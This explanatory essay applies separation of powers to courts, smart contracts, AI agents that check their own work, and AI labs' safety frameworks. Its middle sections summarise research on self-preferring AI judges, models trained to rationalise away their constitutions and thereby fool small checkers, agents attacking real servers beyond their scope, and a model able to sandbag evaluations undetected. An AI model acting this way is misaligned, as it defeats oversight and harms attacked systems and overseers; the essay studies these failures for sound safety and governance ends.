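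Fusing executive and legislative power makes it easier for a government to answer a court by changing the law. In November 2023 the UK Supreme Court held that the government could not lawfully send asylum seekers to Rwanda, because officials there might return them to countries where they faced persecution. The government signed a new treaty with Rwanda, which it argued had solved the problem, and introduced a bill. In April 2024 Parliament passed the bill, which required every decision-maker, including courts, to "conclusively treat" Rwanda as a safe country. The government, here the director, had lost to the court's interpretation and used its majority to settle the disputed fact by statute. Unlike a private reinterpretation, though, this took months of public debate, and a new government abandoned the scheme in July 2024.

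Separate branches don't guarantee stronger checks. Robinson and Torvik (2008), in *Endogenous Presidentialism*, assume that presidents have more power over their own coalitions than prime ministers have. In their model, presidential systems therefore leave more room for politicians to enrich themselves and provide fewer public goods. In the model of Persson, Roland and Tabellini (1997), in *Towards Micropolitical Foundations of Public Finance*, separation instead brings smaller government and less waste, while the cohesion typical of parliaments spreads benefits more equally. The results differ because the models make different assumptions about how the branches deal with each other.

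### Two bodies that have to agree

The same three economists had studied those dealings more closely in *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability* (1997). They start from the fact that a constitution sets out who decides but can't specify every decision, so politicians can use their power for their own benefit. Voters can respond only by voting them out at the next election. The economists use a model to examine whether dividing power between an executive and a legislature gives voters more control.

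In a simplified version with invented numbers, a country can raise at most 100 in taxes each term, and public services cost 40. Politicians value next term's income at 80% of this term's. Voters can't prevent all self-enrichment, so they set a limit, *r*, and re-elect anyone who takes no more than that. Taking *r* every term is worth *r* + 0.8*r* + 0.64*r* and so on, which adds up to 5*r*.

1. **One ruler controls everything.** The ruler could seize all 100 and leave office. To make honesty worthwhile, voters need 5*r* to be at least 100, so they have to tolerate takings of 20 a term.
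2. **Two bodies can each help themselves.** Either can seize whatever the other hasn't taken, so 5*r* must be at least 100 − *r*. Each body gets about 17, and the voters lose 33 instead of 20.
3. **The executive sets taxes and the legislature decides how to spend them.** If the executive raises more than voters want, the legislature pockets the excess and the executive merely loses the election. An executive that likes being in office therefore raises only the approved amount. If that is 50, the legislature can seize at most 50, so 5*r* must be at least 50. The voters tolerate takings of 10 and have 40 left for services.

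Separation makes voters worse off in the second arrangement, a harm Persson and colleagues call a "common pool" problem, and better off in the third. In the third, nobody can steal unless both bodies act, and the two bodies want different things. Voters side with the weaker one, the executive, which has nothing to gain from high taxes. Conflict between the bodies can also reveal information that officials would otherwise keep from voters.

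The difference between the second and third arrangements also applies to Mill Street, although the model has no court and its politicians steal money rather than stretch the meaning of words. If the housing office and the tribunal could each close flats independently, landlords would have two bodies to fear. The tribunal protects them only because the office can't close a flat without the tribunal's finding.

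Collusion would undo the result. In the third arrangement, the legislature's honest income is worth 50 over time. It could promise the executive 40 to raise taxes to 100 and keep 60 for itself, which is more than its honest income. The executive would gain too, unless it valued office very highly. An earlier version, *Separation of Powers and Accountability*, extends the result to parliamentary systems, provided that the rules for appointing the government prevent this kind of deal.

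### Parties across the branches

Political parties give Congress and the president a reason to cooperate. In *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006), the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argue that Madison's theory assumed officials would defend the branch they worked in. American politicians turned out to care more about their party. When one party holds the presidency and both houses of Congress, its members in Congress have little reason to resist the president, and the system works somewhat like a parliamentary one. When control is split between parties, the rivalry Madison expected does appear under the same constitutional text, but it comes from the parties.

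Levinson and Pildes suggest giving the opposition party some checking powers, such as the power to start investigations. A minority that can demand documents has a motive to read them, which a committee chair from the president's party may lack. But the opposition also has a motive to exaggerate what it finds, so it is better suited to monitoring than to judging.

Parties also influence the courts, since American presidents nominate federal judges and a majority of senators confirms them. But judges with life tenure outlast the president who appointed them and need nothing further from the party, whereas legislators want its support at every election. When one party dominates, the separation between directing and interpreting should therefore last longer than the separation between the executive and the legislature, though probably not indefinitely if the same party keeps filling vacancies.

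### Delay and deadlock

When two bodies must agree, sometimes nothing gets done. If an American president and Congress fail to pass a budget on time, as in 1995, no politician immediately loses office, and civil servants and the people who use their services suffer first. An article in Boston Review contrasts this with parliamentary systems, where politicians immediately bear some of the consequences.

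Separating powers may not reduce how often policy changes. Voters who suspect a president of being too fond of foreign wars will punish a failed war more harshly if the president acted alone than if Congress approved it, because approval gives them some assurance that the war didn't merely reflect the president's preferences. Nzelibe and Stephenson (2010), in *Complementary Constraints*, infer that a required vote in Congress blocks some plans but makes presidents bolder about proposing others, so the total number of policy changes need not fall. Stephenson (2013), in *Does Separation of Powers Promote Stability and Moderation?*, adds that laws which are hard to pass are also hard to undo, which gives a party more reason to pass them when it has the chance.

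Nzelibe and Stephenson think voters do best when a president may ask Congress for approval but doesn't have to, because voters can learn something from the president's choice. This depends on voters seeing both the result and who took part in the decision, so the arrangement would be a poor model for interpretation. Few voters will ever learn that a housing office decided not to ask the tribunal what "unsafe" meant, and the landlord can't wait for them to find out.

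Checks that block too much may also lose public support. In 1999, 72% of those voting in Venezuela approved a constitution that abolished one chamber of the legislature and moved some of its powers to President Hugo Chávez. In 2008, 64% of those voting in Ecuador approved giving their president more power. Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik (2013), in *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?*, suggest that poorer voters may have good reason to remove checks. When checks limit what a president can take from office, a rich lobby can bribe the president cheaply, so voters may prefer one who takes more but can't be bought. Forteza and Pereyra (2017) instead emphasise impatience, describing Latin American presidents on both the left and the right who won support for loosening checks by saying that radical reforms were necessary. Gratton and Morelli (2021) similarly observe that voters who want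 swift change may see checks as limits on their own democratic rights.

Most of this evidence concerns presidents and legislatures, which can both refuse to act, whereas a court that hears a case normally has to rule for one side. Giving interpretation to a separate body is therefore more likely to cause delay than deadlock, and letting the housing office close a flat provisionally would reduce that delay.

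## Software and AI agents that judge their own compliance

Software can avoid the delay of a hearing by not holding one, as smart contracts do for agreements on a shared ledger. The program's code is the rule, the computer's execution of that code is the only interpretation that takes effect, and the same execution moves the money. Hildebrandt, whom Sileno quotes, writes that law in this form would "fold enactment, interpretation and application into one stroke".

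One advantage is that nobody can bend the rule in their own favour once the program has started, because nobody interprets it again. Boer and Sileno object that this also prevents anyone from correcting the rule.

### The DAO

In spring 2016, investors put about $150 million worth of ether, the currency of the Ethereum ledger, into a fund called The DAO (for "decentralised autonomous organisation"). The fund had no managers. Investors would vote on projects, and a program would pay for them. The published terms gave the code priority over any plain-language description of it. An investor who disliked the fund's direction could move their share into a new fund.

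When an investor left, the program mistakenly paid out their share before setting their balance to zero. On 17 June 2016 someone used a second program to request the share again between those two steps. The balance still showed the full amount, so The DAO paid again. Repeated requests moved about 3.6 million ether, then worth around $50 million, into a new fund that the attacker controlled.

Whether this was theft depends on whether the rule was the code or what investors thought they had agreed to. The code allowed the attacker to make the same request many times, as an anonymous letter supposedly from the attacker soon argued. But investors thought they had agreed that each of them could withdraw a share only once. A court could have chosen between these readings, but the program had no step for raising the question.

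The correction came from outside the code. The new fund had to hold the money for about four weeks, which gave Ethereum's developers time to write a version of the ledger's software that moved the ether to where investors could reclaim it. Most of the people whose computers maintained the ledger adopted the change on 20 July. A minority refused, arguing that a ledger is worth little if people can rewrite it after a bad outcome. They continued the original ledger as Ethereum Classic, where the attacker kept the gains.

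The people who settled the matter had a stake in the outcome. The DAO held roughly a seventh of all ether, so its collapse threatened anyone who owned the currency, and some of those deciding had invested in the fund. The program made no provision for interpretation, but someone still had to do it. That job fell to whoever could change the software, and there was no procedure for hearing both sides.

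In The DAO, the wording of the code prevailed over its purpose. This was not strictly a short-circuit, because no director distorted the interpretation. Many later smart contracts include a key that lets their developers pause or replace the program. This makes correction possible, but whoever holds the key can change the rule, decide when someone has broken it and move the money.

### Checkers that share a model

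Unlike a smart contract, an agent built on a language model can consider a rule's purpose when interpreting it. The model generates text, and the software around it, called a harness, lets it keep notes, use other programs and take actions. The operator's standing instructions to the model are called the system prompt, and Boer and Sileno treat them as norms when they guide or limit what the agent does. Suppose the housing office tells an agent to draft closure orders only for flats that are "unsafe". The agent then has to interpret "unsafe" as well as finish the task.

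A common safeguard is to have a language model check the draft before it goes out, but the check adds little if the same model wrote the draft in the same session. Any mistaken idea of "unsafe" that the model learned in training will affect both the draft and the check, and the session already contains the case for closing the flat. Boer and Sileno expect such a checker to treat the draft as its own and defend it.

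*Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) compares how models rate identical outputs with and without signs that the model had produced them. Models rated the outputs as more correct and less harmful when they seemed to be their own. The effect appeared to be stronger for poor outputs, which a check is supposed to catch, and extra reasoning did not remove it. When the models were operating a computer, the change in rating was sometimes large enough to let an unsafe action through.

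Opening a fresh session and not naming the author should therefore help, but the checker and the drafter still share the same training. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares how models rank their own answers to medical questions with how a panel of other models ranks the same answers. Every model ranked its own answer higher than the panel did, and hiding the names removed only about 8% of the bias. The models also favoured answers from related models about as much as their own. A housing office that replaced its checker with a model related to the drafting model might therefore gain very little.

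A judge may prefer its own work because that work is better, which is not bias. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a review of research on this problem, notes that simple comparisons can mix up the two. Having different judges rank the same answer, as the medical study did, avoids much of this problem. Judges may also prefer text simply because it is familiar. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested this on a measure where 1 means no self-preference. Among the texts most familiar to each judge, the score was still 1.48 for programming tasks, though only 1.03 for health questions. The judges used rubrics, or lists of specific criteria, but these did not eliminate self-preference.

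### Applicants and recruiters with the same model

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, examined how models' preference for their own writing could affect job seekers. They had several models write a new opening summary for each of 2,245 human-written résumés from before language models were in wide use. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human one for the same candidate.

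Most models chose their own summaries far more often than the human ones. After adjusting for measurable features of the writing, Xu and colleagues put GPT-4o's bias at 82 percentage points, meaning it would choose its own summary 91% of the time and the human one 9%. In a smaller test with human annotators, the models chose their own summaries even when the annotators thought the human version was better.

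To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. In each round, five candidates appeared twice, once with a summary written by a human and once with one written by the evaluating model, and four of the ten résumés were shortlisted for interviews. Résumés with the model's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The gap was widest in business jobs such as sales and accounting.

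Boer and Sileno cite this result to show that a checker needs independence. The result only partly supports this claim, because the simulation compared AI writing with human writing. When the models chose between their own summaries and another model's, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own, but GPT-4o tended to choose DeepSeek-V3's, and the test against human annotators found no significant self-preference. An applicant who used a different model from the recruiter's might have done nearly as well as one who used the same model.

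Xu and colleagues also tried two remedies. One was an instruction to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the summary. The other gave two small models a vote alongside the original evaluator.

| Evaluating model | Bias towards its own summary over a human one | With the instruction | With two small models voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 points | 61 points | 30 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 points | 30 points | 23 points |
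| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 points | 60 points | 29 points |

Outvoting the evaluator worked better than instructing it, much as warnings had little effect on human negotiators. But the small models may show less bias partly because they are worse at telling summaries apart. An unbiased panel could still pick the wrong candidates, which the bias figures don't measure.

### Learning to explain away a rule

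Self-preference concerns how a model judges finished work, but an agent can also bend a rule while it is still deciding what to do. Howe and Carroll (2025) studied this in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* by giving a model a tendency and then a rule that conflicted with it.

Howe and Carroll trained Llama 3 8B, a small language model, with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earns a reward. In one version, they rewarded answers that complied with harmful requests. In the other four, they rewarded consistently choosing one kind of option in everyday decisions: the safe one, the risky one, the immediate payoff or the later payoff. The model produced 16 answers to each request, and they used the best- and worst-scoring ones for training. They repeated this for ten rounds.

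Howe and Carroll then tested the model on about 60 new requests per setting, with a "constitution" in its instructions that required the opposite of what training had rewarded. For instance, a model trained to prefer later payoffs was now instructed to recommend immediate ones. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the researchers could see how it dealt with the conflict.

In all five settings, the model followed the constitution less as training went on, and its reasoning increasingly twisted the constitution's principles to fit the trained answer. In one case, the reasoning defended writing a racist essay because it would make people angry and so help the fight against racism. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, scored the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated, meaning it worked towards a conclusion already chosen). One author scored 50 examples by hand,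 and 46 of those scores were within a point of the larger model's.

This is close to what Boer and Sileno fear. The trained tendency corresponds to the commitment, the constitution is the norm, and the same system that tends toward the result also interprets what the norm allows. This example goes somewhat further than their argument, which concerns cases that a norm leaves open. Here the constitution prescribes the immediate payoff, so there is little doubt about which payoff to choose.

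Howe and Carroll next asked whether the reasoning would mislead a checker. They gave the checker, an untrained copy of Llama 3 8B, the constitution and the answer, with and without the reasoning. As training progressed, the checker more often caught a violation from the answer alone but approved the same answer when it could also read the reasoning. The reasoning could have misled the checker even if it accurately recorded how the model reached its answer, because the thinking itself was slanted.

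Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did much better as a checker, and at most two of the 60 cases in each setting fooled it. But companies often use small, cheap models to monitor large ones, and Howe and Carroll doubt that a larger checker will always be available for the most capable systems.

The experiment has some weaknesses. It used one small model and ran each version once. In the four everyday settings, the instructions asked the model for its preferred answer before asking it to consider the constitution, which probably encouraged it to justify that answer. When Howe and Carroll simply told the model to follow the constitution, it complied more often, but in most settings compliance still fell during training. Every training example also rewarded the unwanted behaviour, whereas a company would more likely reward it by accident in a few.

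A natural objection is that the model was given its constitution too late, and that developers should train the rules in from the start. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested this with a newer model, gpt-oss-20b. They trained it on a constitution of five rules, including avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation, until it reliably followed most of them. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests that had been rewritten as maths problems.

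The original model, which had no constitution, gave harmful answers to 8% of such requests before this training and 82% after 60 steps. The models with the constitution had reached only 60% by then, but after 120 steps they were about level with the original. But in 92% of their harmful answers, the models with the constitution argued that their rules did not apply, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The original model argued this way in 34% of its harmful answers.

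Part of that gap is unsurprising, since a model that has learned more about its rules has more to explain away when it breaks them. Still, knowing the rules better did not keep the models following them for long, and mostly changed how they broke them. Showing the models the constitution again did not restore their refusals, and whether the constitution had explained the reasons for its rules made little difference.

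Khursheed and colleagues connect their findings to recent incidents, including one in which a Claude model kept attacking real computers after reasoning that they were simulated. That is a claim about how to classify something, like the claim that looking at a map does not count as operating a phone. In another of these incidents, OpenAI agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, although they had noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope.

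### Designs with separate branches

Several designers have responded by borrowing the three branches of government directly. In *A Checks-and-Balances Framework for Context-Aware Ethical AI Alignment*, Chang (2025) makes the language model the executive, which generates answers. A component called DIKE acts as the legislature and sets ethical constraints, and another called ERIS acts as the judiciary and interprets them for a particular cultural context through cross-examination between opposing positions. Chang reports only preliminary studies.

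This is close to Boer and Sileno's mapping but leaves open how independent the judiciary is. Two copies of one model that argue opposite sides may well find more objections than a single copy would, since people randomly assigned a side soon start to see the case from that side. But the copies would still share any errors from their training.

Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, takes interpretation away from language models altogether. Goujon, an engineer at IBM, calls the design AAM/5C and intends it for companies whose computer systems have hundreds of interacting parts. An agent's action has to pass through four stages before it takes effect:

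1. A language-model agent proposes the action but cannot carry it out.
2. A policy engine, which is an ordinary program that applies written rules, approves or refuses it.
3. A separate layer issues a single-use permission that expires in less than a second.
4. A checkpoint compares the permission with the action and blocks anything that doesn't match.

Suppose an agent proposes cutting a product's price by 15%, but the company's signed policy caps cuts at 10%. The engine rejects the proposal, and the agent has to plan again. If the agent then proposes 8%, the engine approves only that cut.

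The most useful idea in the design is that an approval may rest only on facts confirmed by some component other than the agent. The agent's account of its intentions can make the engine stricter but never more lenient. If the agent reports that its price cut fits the company's goals poorly, the ceiling drops, but a favorable report doesn't raise it. In Mill Street, the closure agent's statement that the staircase is dangerous could not support an approval without an inspector's signed record. The rule prevents a director from supplying the evidence for its own approval, which a separate judge alone does not.

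Goujon has one person draft the policy and two others sign any change that gives the agents more freedom. One of those two also defines the business objectives, so the person who directs the agents takes part in setting their limits. That person cannot loosen the limits alone, because the change also needs the signature of an auditor, who is not allowed to draft the policies under review.

Other proposals concern societies of agents that trade or work together. In *AgentCity* (2026), agents make the working rules, software carries them out and people adjudicate. The agents may set budgets and deadlines, but people set the terms on which the system rates the agents' performance. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) also divides power three ways and keeps the agents that do high-level reasoning from carrying out tasks. Both rely on smart contracts to keep the branches separate. AgentCity's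 human adjudicators could supply the interpretation that The DAO lacked, provided they can act in time. If they don't, the software can freeze suspicious activity by itself.

*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) applies separation of powers to buildings, where one agent might act for a tenant, another for the landlord and a third for the electricity network. A computer model of the building checks the agents' decisions before the equipment carries them out. If the agents agree on a heating plan that breaks a higher rule, the command never reaches the boiler. Ghoroghi admits that the model can be wrong and says people should therefore be given reasons, a way to appeal and a remedy.

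Most of this work is far from proven. Ghoroghi offers a research agenda, and Goujon reports no empirical results and labels the book's performance figures as targets. Researchers have tested the enforcement of fixed rules more thoroughly. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) measures how much usefulness its design gives up for security. It also describes Progent, a system that limits the tools an agent may use and has results on three sets of security tests. These tests concern whether software can stop an agent from breaking a clear rule, not whether a separate interpreter reads an unclear rule more fairly.

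### Shared errors, collusion and open wording

An extra checker helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from those of the agent it checks. Say the closure agent misreads "unsafe" in ten draft orders. A checker that misses one error in ten, whatever the cause, will on average let one of those orders through, but a checker that misreads the word the same way will let all ten through, even if it does well on other kinds of error.

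Adding more checkers also blocks more legitimate work. Boer and Sileno imagine three models in a row, each with a safety filter that is right 90% of the time. If the filters err independently and each wrongly stops a tenth of harmless requests, only 73% (0.9³) get through all three. Independence helps several checkers catch violations, but it also makes their false alarms add up.

Separating roles can also fail if agents approve one another's requests. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* quotes an analysis which says that people cannot approve their own requests, but "Agents can, by routing through each other." Szabo's "required conspiracy" assumes that fraud needs at least two people willing to take the risk. Two copies of the same model may not need to conspire, because whatever inclines one to make a bad request may incline the other to grant it.

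Goujon's design makes collusion harder by giving the decision to a program that doesn't negotiate. Goujon concedes that the argument against collusion is informal. Someone could defeat the whole arrangement by taking over the component that issues the engine's decisions or by corrupting the sources that vouch for the facts.

A policy engine also needs rules that it can compute. It can compare a discount with a ceiling, or check whether a flat's only exit is a wooden staircase, but it cannot determine whether a flat is "unsafe". *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* makes the same distinction. Once people have interpreted a norm and classified the facts, software can assess the case without ambiguity, but people can still dispute the interpretation and the classification.

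Designers can replace a word that is open to interpretation with a measurable condition, but then whoever writes the condition becomes the interpreter, and the condition will fit some future cases badly. They can ask a language model whether the word applies, but this brings back the biases the engine was supposed to avoid. Or they can send the case to a person. Goujon does this for anything outside the policy, and accepts that the system will save less work as a result.

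### Withholding reasons and allowing appeals

Boer and Sileno's first remedy is to give the checker less information. If it sees only part of the drafting model's information, it cannot simply repeat the same reasoning. Howe and Carroll's results support this, since their small checker, when shown only the answer, caught violations that it missed after reading the model's argument. In Mill Street, the checker could receive the bylaw, the inspector's record and the proposed order, but not the agent's explanation of why the flat qualifies. Boer and Sileno also favour checkers of a different kind, such as programs that verify a formal proof.

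Withholding the reasoning can hide evidence, because an agent may state a bad plan openly in its reasoning and then take an action that looks harmless. Khursheed and colleagues cite earlier research in which monitors caught cheating on programming tasks far more often when they could read an agent's reasoning than when they saw only its actions. One way to get the benefits of both approaches would be to run the check with and without the reasoning and send the case to a person whenever the verdicts differ. Howe and Carroll used that comparison to find the failures they reported, but they did not test it as a safeguard.

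A checker that accepts a rationalisation won't refer the case for further review, so something other than the checker's own suspicion must trigger that review. Howe and Carroll make this point about systems in which a small model passes doubtful cases to a larger one. If a good rationalisation removes the small model's doubt, it doesn't pass the case on. Sending a random sample of approved cases to a stronger reviewer would catch some of these.

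The person affected by a decision can start an appeal even when the checker has no doubts about it. According to Boer and Sileno, engineers mostly aim for good average performance, whereas legal systems are built around the case in which someone complains. They argue that anyone who automates an institution's work must say how a complaint reaches somebody with the power to change the decision. Sileno would build this into the software, with set points at which a court or another competent body can overturn a result and feed the correction back into the rules. The investors in The DAO had to improvise an appeal process in about a month.

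Appeals only work if someone can undo the action. Goujon requires a person to approve any irreversible action beforehand, whatever its importance, and wants every other autonomous action to be reversible within five minutes. A closure order could be reversed that quickly while it is still a document. Cancelling it achieves much less once the tenants have moved out and found somewhere else to live, so a closure agent should probably never make the final decision.

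People are also slow and expensive compared with software. Goujon's target is for the controls to refuse fewer than 0.5% of legitimate actions. If a company's agents take 100,000 legitimate actions a day, that would still allow nearly 500 wrongful refusals, some of which would need a person's attention. In Goujon's central cost estimate, the people who govern the agents account for 60% of the running costs. Reviewers with too many cases may start approving everything, so Goujon tells auditors to treat a policy engine that never refuses as a warning sign.

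It also matters who hears the appeal. If the landlord's complaint goes to the head of the housing office, who set the agent's target for closures, a person reviews the decision instead of software, but whoever directs the agent still decides what "unsafe" means. The complaint would have to go to the tribunal, which would need access to the agent's records and the power to make the office change its instructions to the agent.

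## AI developers and governments that interpret their own rules

A housing office can check its AI agent carefully, but someone else has already decided that the underlying model was safe to release. For the most capable models, that is usually the company that built it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. These companies publish safety frameworks that name dangerous capabilities, set a threshold for each, and list the safeguards a model needs once it crosses one. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts an early example from 2023, when Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Companies make such commitments to limit themselves, and the commitments matter most when a company badly wants to release something.

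### Thresholds, verdicts and releases

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It requires safeguards before release for models with High capability, which make an existing danger significantly worse, and also during development for models with Critical capability, which create a new kind of danger.

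A committee of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reads the test results, judges which level a model has reached and whether its safeguards are good enough, and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee makes all final decisions, including how much remaining risk to accept. The chief executive also appoints the group's members and chair, gives the members one-year terms, and may decide without them. Changes to the framework follow the same procedure. One person can therefore make the final decision on what the rules are, whether a model satisfies them, and whether to release it.

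OpenAI's board can reverse these decisions, but it depends largely on reports from the executives it is reviewing. Adam Smith wanted judges whom the executive could not remove on a whim, and members of the Safety Advisory Group have little such protection. The group also needs staff to do the testing. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

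The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gave the main decisions to two people, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. The board approved changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now publishes Risk Reports on its deployed models. Since April, the Trust has been able to request an outside review of these reports, and it must approve the reviewers Anthropic selects (Anthropic, 2026, log of changes).

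Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) sets "critical capability levels". Once a model reaches one, Google makes it generally available only after an internal governance body accepts a written case that it is safe.

| Company | Who sets the thresholds | Who judges the model | Who decides on release | Who else can step in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The chief executive or a delegate, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | The Safety Advisory Group, which the executive can overrule | The chief executive or a delegate | The board can reverse the decision |
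| Anthropic | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (2025 version) | The same two officers (2025 version) | The same two officers (2025 version) | The Trust can request an outside review and approves the reviewers |
| Google DeepMind | The company | The company's own evaluators and governance bodies | A governance body inside Google | No outside body has a veto |

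All three companies consult outside experts, but none gives an outsider a vote on release. OpenAI brings in third-party evaluators if it decides that a model warrants deeper testing and suitable evaluators are available, so it also controls when outsiders can examine a model closely.

### "Halt further development"

If a model has Critical cyber capability, the *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The 2025 text gives illustrative safeguards for High models but none for Critical ones. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical capability.

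On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in an unreleased model called Astra, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). That summer it had also paused some training for two weeks after agents running on another of its models broke into Hugging Face. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold, but smaller-scale training continued, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In mid-August the company was still preparing a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

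The large run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It released the model two days later.

Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on what "halt" and "development" mean. If any further training counts as development, the company broke the rule in August. OpenAI said it did the smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and validate its safeguards, and it is hard to see how anyone could test a model's safeguards without running it. One could therefore read the rule as forbidding work that makes the model more capable but allowing work that makes it safer. That distinction is sensible, but it isn't in the framework, and the only people who could adopt it wanted to release Astra.

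The Critical standard raises a similar difficulty. *Path to Astra* says safeguards must cover two dangers, malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself, and concludes in the same post that Astra's safeguards cover both. OpenAI may well have settled on the standard internally some weeks earlier, but outsiders had no chance to comment before the company declared that it had met the standard.

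OpenAI's evidence was substantial. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI also let only a small group of testers use Astra's most advanced cyber abilities at first. But OpenAI designed the test modelled on the Hugging Face incident and interpreted the results itself. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra, when told to evade monitoring, can deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught. OpenAI has not found Astra doing this unprompted, but good test results are less reassuring if the model can fake them.

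The episode only partly illustrates the risk of one actor both directing and interpreting. An interpreter who always favoured the director would have found that Astra fell just short of Critical, but OpenAI reached a conclusion that delayed its own product. It had more freedom in deciding what followed, because the framework did not define what a halt involved or which safeguards would end it.

OpenAI loosened an earlier commitment when it adopted the 2025 version. It had previously said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk", and Fortune (2025) reported that safety and security experts were split over the change. The new version also lets OpenAI lower its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. If it does, OpenAI must acknowledge this publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and judge for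 itself that lowering the requirements does not meaningfully raise the overall risk.

### Footnotes and definitions at Anthropic

Anthropic is a clearer example of a company rewording a safeguard just before a release. On 14 May 2025 it amended a footnote to its ASL-3 Security Standard, which protects a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. The footnote had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state from the threats the standard covers, and the amendment extended this to sophisticated insiders in general. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard.

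Anthropic called the change a minor revision and recorded it in a public changelog. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, objected that a company should not lower its requirements at the last minute to meet them. A defender could answer that no company can easily protect its weights from its most skilled and trusted staff, and that admitting this is better than promising something it can't deliver. That would justify the new footnote but not its timing. If Anthropic had made the change a year earlier, critics could have argued about the security risk without having to ask whether the release date had influenced the decision.

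In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for speeding up AI research, but conceded that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The rewritten policy then redefined the threshold as compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities advance or the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of advance.

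Suppose AI lets every researcher do twice as much work, but a shortage of chips means that capabilities advance only 30% faster. The company would have crossed the threshold if the threshold concerned productivity, but not if it concerned the rate of advance. Anthropic chose the second reading, under which a company would probably cross the threshold later. It says the change did not significantly alter the policy's substance, and the original wording does fit its reading better, but it was settling an ambiguity in a rule that could bind it within months.

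The same April update makes clear that Anthropic remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, even if the policy doesn't require it. In Hohfeld's terms, this is a liberty, which only the company can decide to use, whereas the 2023 commitment was a duty, which anyone could hold the company to.

Anthropic has also relaxed a rule after failing to meet it. In 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days later than the three-month interval in its policy allowed. It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that tight deadlines led to rushed tests. The explanation is plausible, and the company disclosed the lapse itself. But a company that misses a deadline set by someone else usually can't extend it on its own.

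### Who interprets a model's constitution

Developers also write rules for their models. Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution, and OpenAI publishes a *Model Spec* describing how its models should behave. In ordinary use, the model interprets these texts first, often within seconds and with nobody watching.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution tells Claude to choose the interpretation that makes the document most coherent, considering its wording, Anthropic's explanations and Claude's understanding of the company's intentions. If the people Claude works for disagree about safety, Anthropic's official decision-making processes prevail. OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks instructions by their source, placing OpenAI's rules above instructions from developers and users, and tells the model to consider the intention behind an instruction as well as its wording. The 2025 version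 tells the model to default to inaction if two of the highest-ranking principles conflict.

Users can complain about an answer, but they have no independent body to appeal to. Developers can also retrain a model until it interprets the text as they want. Kings could dismiss judges, but few governments have had this kind of control over them. Retraining helps when a model has started explaining away its rules, as Howe and Carroll's models did, but it also means the model is not independent of the company whose rules it interprets.

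### What the laws would move outside

Legislators have begun to remove some of these steps from the companies' control. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days. The state's Attorney General can seek penalties from a company that fails to follow its own framework, so a California judge could have the final say on what the framework means.

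SB 53 also defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* reserves the term "severe harm" for thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI responded to the new rules with a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which uses figures much like California's and serves as the company's official framework under SB 53. The *Preparedness Framework* continues alongside it.

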